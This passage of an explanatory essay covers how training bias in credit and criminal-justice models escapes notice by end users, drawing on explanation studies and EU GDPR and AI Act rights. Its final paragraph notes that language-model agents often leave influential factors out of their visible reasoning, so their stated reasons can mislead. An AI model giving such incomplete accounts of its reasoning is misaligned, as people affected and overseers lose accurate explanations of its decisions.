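But the researchers had trained this classifier on 140 models that they had already labelled as biased or normal. A developer could create similar examples by planting signals in copies of the training data, but these would cover only the signals the developer thought to plant.

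## Why end users seldom see training bias

Developers who compare thousands of explanations still overlook some biases. An end user normally sees one explanation of a decision about them and seldom learns what the model decided about anyone else.

### Two groups of 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people in the west of a city and 1,000 in the east apply to the same bank for a loan. Most people in the east belong to an ethnic minority. The two groups have the same spread of incomes and debts and are equally likely to repay, yet the bank's classifier approves 60% of the western applicants and 40% of the eastern ones. The gap comes from the training data, which includes many defaults in the east after a factory closed there years ago. From this data the classifier learned to apply a stricter debt limit to eastern postcodes, though nobody at the bank intended it to.

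| Debts as a share of income | Applicants in each group | West | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 400 | Approved | Approved |
| 20% to 30% | 200 | Approved | Refused |
| Over 30% | 400 | Refused | Refused |

The bank sends everyone it refuses a letter saying the reason is that their debts are too high for their income. This is true of all 1,000 refused applicants, because each would have got the loan with lower debts. But 200 of them, all in the east, would also have got it with the same debts and a western postcode. Their letters are identical to the other 800, so they have no reason to ask about postcodes.

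Applicants might notice the bias if the bank's letter included Shapley values, measured from the average approval rate of 0.5. An eastern applicant with debts at 25% of income would get −0.3 for the postcode and −0.2 for the debts, a strong hint that something is wrong. An eastern applicant with debts over 30% would get −0.05 and −0.45, and would probably blame the debts. The hint also depends on the classifier using one recognisable feature. If it inferred the district from thirty details, such as the branch where the applicant opened an account, the −0.3 might be divided among so many scores that none stood out.

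Applicants could also compare results with each other, but they would need many results to see the bias. If ten people from each side of the city compared theirs, the eastern ten would do at least as well as the western ten about a quarter of the time, by luck. With all 2,000 results, the gap is about nine times its standard error, so luck can't explain it. Even then, applicants who knew only each other's results couldn't rule out the innocent explanation that eastern applicants owe more. The bank's modelling team can rule it out by comparing people with similar debts. Among those who owe between 20% and 30% of their income, the classifier approved all 200 in the west and none in the east.

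### What the applicant would need to know

Even an applicant who heard about the stricter limit would not know whether it was a mistake or reflected a real difference in risk today. The bank can check the dates of the defaults and find that they follow the factory closure, but the applicant has no access to the loan records.

Recognising a training bias can also require knowing what the developers wanted. In the Pac-Man study by Huber and colleagues, people without training in AI could often name the goal that an agent had learned, such as collecting power pills, but they could not tell from the clips whether the researchers had intended that goal (they had). Similarly, someone who watched the CoinRun agent on its training levels would see it reach the coin and have no reason to suspect a bias. The developers' intent matters less for discrimination, since a person refused a loan because of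 their ethnicity can object whatever the bank intended.

Explanations can also be hard to understand. For *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten people who use explanation tools in their work with reinforcement learning. One had to describe how saliency maps worked every time they presented them to end users. Even users who knew saliency maps could not easily tell how the highlighted parts had led to the decision. Another interviewee warned that users without the patience or background to follow an explanation tend to rely on it too much.

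Technical knowledge alone is not enough to detect training bias, however. About half of the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had trained a machine learning model, but without a warning the group as a whole did not reject the biased classifier. A developer's main advantages are access to the data and to many cases. One practitioner Wu and colleagues interviewed had a self-driving car that often crashed at roundabouts. Explanations showed that the car treated a roundabout as a crossroads and looked for traffic lights that weren't there. Each explanation covered a single decision, but the developer knew which decisions to examine because the car had crashed at roundabouts many times.

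### Who receives explanations in practice

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, a study of how organisations use explanations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described what their organisations had tried or deployed. In most deployments, the explanations went to the model's own engineers, who used them to debug the model or check it before release. No interviewee reported deploying a global explanation, although some had studied them in research. The interviews may have missed some global explanations because they concentrated on local methods, which Bhatt and colleagues considered the most relevant to end users.

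The paper describes eight deployments in detail. Engineers received the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators received them in the other three. None of the eight gave explanations to loan applicants or to people whose posts a moderator might remove. Loan officers are end users too, but they see many cases, so they have a better chance than any one applicant of noticing that people from the east of the city do badly.

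The organisations had several reasons for keeping explanations from the people affected. Their experts often disagreed with the explanations, partly because models had picked up spurious correlations. Engineers found these disagreements useful for debugging, but the organisations did not want customers to see them. As a result, the explanations most likely to reveal a training bias stayed with the developers. Some explanations also carried privacy risks, and others took too long to compute. One insurer, for example, wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow, and many of the customers it found were outliers who influenced everyone's premium.

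One company that explains credit models for banks planned to show the banks' risk analysts a global explanation, an average of the Shapley values over all refused applicants.

These interviews took place in 2019, and practice may have changed since. The 2026 review by Vineis and colleagues suggests that developers are still the main audience, at least in research on language-model agents.

### Surrogates that hide race

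End users may miss the bias even when they are given a global explanation. Suppose the bank published a simple surrogate of its classifier: "We refuse applicants whose debts exceed 30% of their income." This rule matches the classifier's decision for 1,800 of the 2,000 applicants, or 90%. The other 200 are all eastern applicants whom the classifier refused because of their postcode. A reader who knew only the 90% figure might reasonably think the rule was a good summary.

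A surrogate can hide a bias even if it matches the model perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with an example that has two perfectly correlated features. The model uses the one people object to and the surrogate uses the other, but their outputs are always the same. Similarly, if a bank's eastern customers all used one branch and nobody else did, the bank could replace "eastern postcode" with the branch's name in its published rule, and the rule would still match the model in every case.

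Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested how such surrogates affect trust. They took records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States and asked 47 law students which of the 37 features a model should and should not use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender and to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the other two. The classifier was a readable set of rules, so they could show it to people directly. They also built three surrogates of it. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier or one surrogate and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

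| Shown to the student | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the classifier | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| A surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| A surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| A surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Surrogates that left out race and gender led most students to trust a model that nearly everyone rejected when they saw its actual rules. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

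About ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is very large. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the surrogates to mislead, so the result does not show how often surrogates built in good faith would mislead. It could still happen by accident, because a developer who wants a short surrogate will leave out any feature that the others can replace, and race is often such a feature.

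The study is also evidence that people who aren't developers can recognise bias in a global explanation. When race and gender were visible, nine out of ten students refused to trust the model. In a smaller follow-up, six other students could question the system, such as by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. In the main study, then, what the students could detect depended on what the explanation's writer had chosen to include.

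### Lay people judging fairness

The clearest comparison of local and global explanations of a biased classifier also used criminal justice data. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a simple model to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The data came from Broward County, Florida, where judges had used COMPAS, a commercial tool for the same purpose. The researchers trained one version on the raw data, which is known for its racial bias, and another on data they had altered to reduce that bias. The weight on being African American was 0.177 in the first version and −0.036 in the second.

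They recruited 160 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person saw six defendants, all judged by the same version of the model and explained in the same style, and rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7. One of the defendants, "Iliana", was a young African American woman whom the raw-data model expected to reoffend. The four styles explained this as follows:

| Style | Scope | Explanation |
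|---|---|---|
| Influence | Global | Plus and minus signs for the weight of each attribute, with one plus for African American and four for ages 18 to 29 |
| Demographic | Global | The share of each group in the data who reoffended, such as 55% of African American and 40% of white defendants |
| Sensitivity | Local | The changes that would reverse the prediction, such as being white or being over 39 |
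| Case-based | Local | Six of the ten people in the data with identical records reoffended |

Local explanations were better at exposing unfairness in particular cases. For some defendants, like Iliana, changing only their race would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others, and the difference was larger with local explanations, especially sensitivity explanations. The overall interaction between explanation style and type of case fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), but the comparison between sensitivity and influence explanations was significant (p = 0.02).

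The result for bias in the model as a whole was less clear. Participants rated the raw-data model as less fair than the corrected one (p = 0.03), although each had seen only one of the two. So people without access to the training data did notice the bias to some extent. But Dodge and colleagues do not report that global explanations made it easier to notice. Among people who already trusted machine learning, global explanations made the predictions seem fairer. This contradicts the simple claim that local explanations expose problems with single cases and global ones expose problems with the model.

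The study also made the bias easier to find than it would be in practice. Race changed the prediction for only 23 of roughly a thousand defendants, all close to the dividing line between the two predictions. Dodge and colleagues included two such defendants in the six cases they showed each participant. A sensitivity explanation mentions race only to these defendants, so about 98% of real defendants would see no mention of it. An influence explanation would show every defendant the weight on race.

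A third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral factor, and as a group they did not rate the raw-data model as any less fair. A few participants suspected a problem with the data, including one who wondered whether the figures for African Americans were biased. Almost all of them had seen demographic or case-based explanations, which describe the people in the data.

Journalists at ProPublica had already exposed the bias in COMPAS without any explanations, reporting that the tool often overestimated the risk that African American defendants would reoffend. They could not inspect its internals, but they had records of thousands of defendants and what they later did, so they could make the same kind of comparison as the bank's modelling team.

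### Seven developers and seven end users

After their interviews, Wu and colleagues tested an explanation tool called LangXRL with seven developers of reinforcement learning agents and seven people who used those developers' models. For each action, the tool hides one object at a time from the agent and measures how much the agent's choice changes. It then fills in a sentence about what the agent observed, what it did and what the action achieved, for example that a pedestrian was moving to the right, so the car braked to avoid them. Users can replay a run and change what the agent observed to see whether it would have acted differently.

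The researchers replaced the agent's action with a different one at ten moments in a driving simulation and asked participants to report anything abnormal. The seven developers found 87.1% of the altered actions (61 of 70) with LangXRL and 66.2% with an older system that gave plain-text explanations. They also reported 33 unaltered actions, and other practitioners agreed that 27 of these were abnormal.

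Wu and colleagues reported the rate of finding faults only for developers, so this is not evidence that developers find faults and end users don't. The end users rated how well they knew when the agent would work, and their median answer was 6 out of 7 with LangXRL and 5 with the older system. The researchers inserted the altered actions after training, so those were not training biases, though some of the 27 others may have been.

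One participant's comment is more relevant than the scores. This participant, who spoke of using the model rather than building it, learned from explanations of single actions that the car always ignored bicycles coming from the right. The agent's developers presumably did not intend this pattern. But the tool also let people replay entire runs and alter the agent's observations, which a passenger in a real car cannot do.

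### What European law gives the individual

In the European Union, a refused applicant can demand an explanation. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right broadly in a 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA. If a company relies heavily on an automated credit score when deciding whether to sign a contract with someone, the score itself counts as an automated decision, and the person has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

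In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase requires. Its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which did not properly explain the result. The Court ruled that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be a suitable explanation, and amounts to a counterfactual one.

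By this standard, the bank's letter about debts looks incomplete because it leaves out the postcode. If the bank also had to tell eastern applicants that a western postcode would have changed the result, the 200 people harmed by the bias would find out, but they would not learn how many others it had affected. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. An authority can therefore learn more than the applicant.

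Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that a company or public body takes on the basis of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person whom such a decision significantly harms can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it also covers a loan officer's decision to follow the model's advice. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, but a bank that bought its classifier from another company may know little more about the training data than the applicant does.

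Article 86 formally applies already, but its effect is uncertain. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the types of system that Article 86 covers, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Entry into Force and Application*, delays only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the delayed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a bank could argue that Article 86 does not cover its classifier because the classifier does not yet count as high-risk.

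The 2026 regulation also made it easier for organisations to look for bias themselves. Comparing approval rates by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which the GDPR normally protects strictly. Companies that build or use AI systems may now process such data, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. They may not share the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions protect people's privacy, but they also mean that only the organisation can make the comparison that reveals the gap between east and west. Makers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but for most other organisations this is voluntary.

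### When an agent makes many decisions

Both rights start from one result, which fits a loan refusal well but fits less well when the bank uses a reinforcement learning agent to adjust each customer's credit limit every few months. Suppose a customer with an eastern postcode steadily owes €900 and has a limit of €2,000. In March the agent lowers the limit to €1,000, which it would not have done for a western postcode. The customer is now using 90% of the limit instead of 45%. In June the agent lowers the limit again, to €900, because it lowers the limit of anyone who uses more than 80%.

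The customer asks about the June decision. The bank answers that the customer was using 90% of their limit, and that the agent would have left the limit alone if usage had been below 80%. This is a true and complete explanation of the action in that state, because the agent did not use the postcode in June. But usage was that high only because of what the agent had done in March. The training bias affected the June decision through the state, and an explanation of that decision alone can't reveal it.

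The Court's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result is ambiguous here. If the bank changes the postcode only in June, the result is the same. If it changes the postcode in March and recalculates everything since, the customer keeps the €2,000 limit. The recalculation also requires assumptions about what the customer would have done with a higher limit. The ruling was about a credit score and does not settle which comparison a company should make. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment as referring to the procedure used to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile". One could argue that the result here is the current limit, so the procedure includes the March decision.

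Article 86 refers to "a decision" and requires it to have a significant effect. The customer could ask about March separately, but only if they knew that March mattered. If the agent had lowered the limit by €100 a month for eleven months, each cut might be too small to qualify, although together they reduced the limit by more than half. A sequence-level explanation of the whole period would answer this customer's question better, but it would not show whether the agent treats eastern customers worse in general. Showing that would require comparing many customers' limits over time, because a small difference in the early decisions can grow with each later one.

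An employer might use a language-model agent to screen job applicants by reading their files, searching the web and ranking the results in dozens of steps. The agent leaves a written record of its reasoning, which the employer could summarize for a rejected applicant. But models often omit from their visible answers something that influenced them, so an employer who relies on the agent's stated reasons could unknowingly give the applicant a false explanation.
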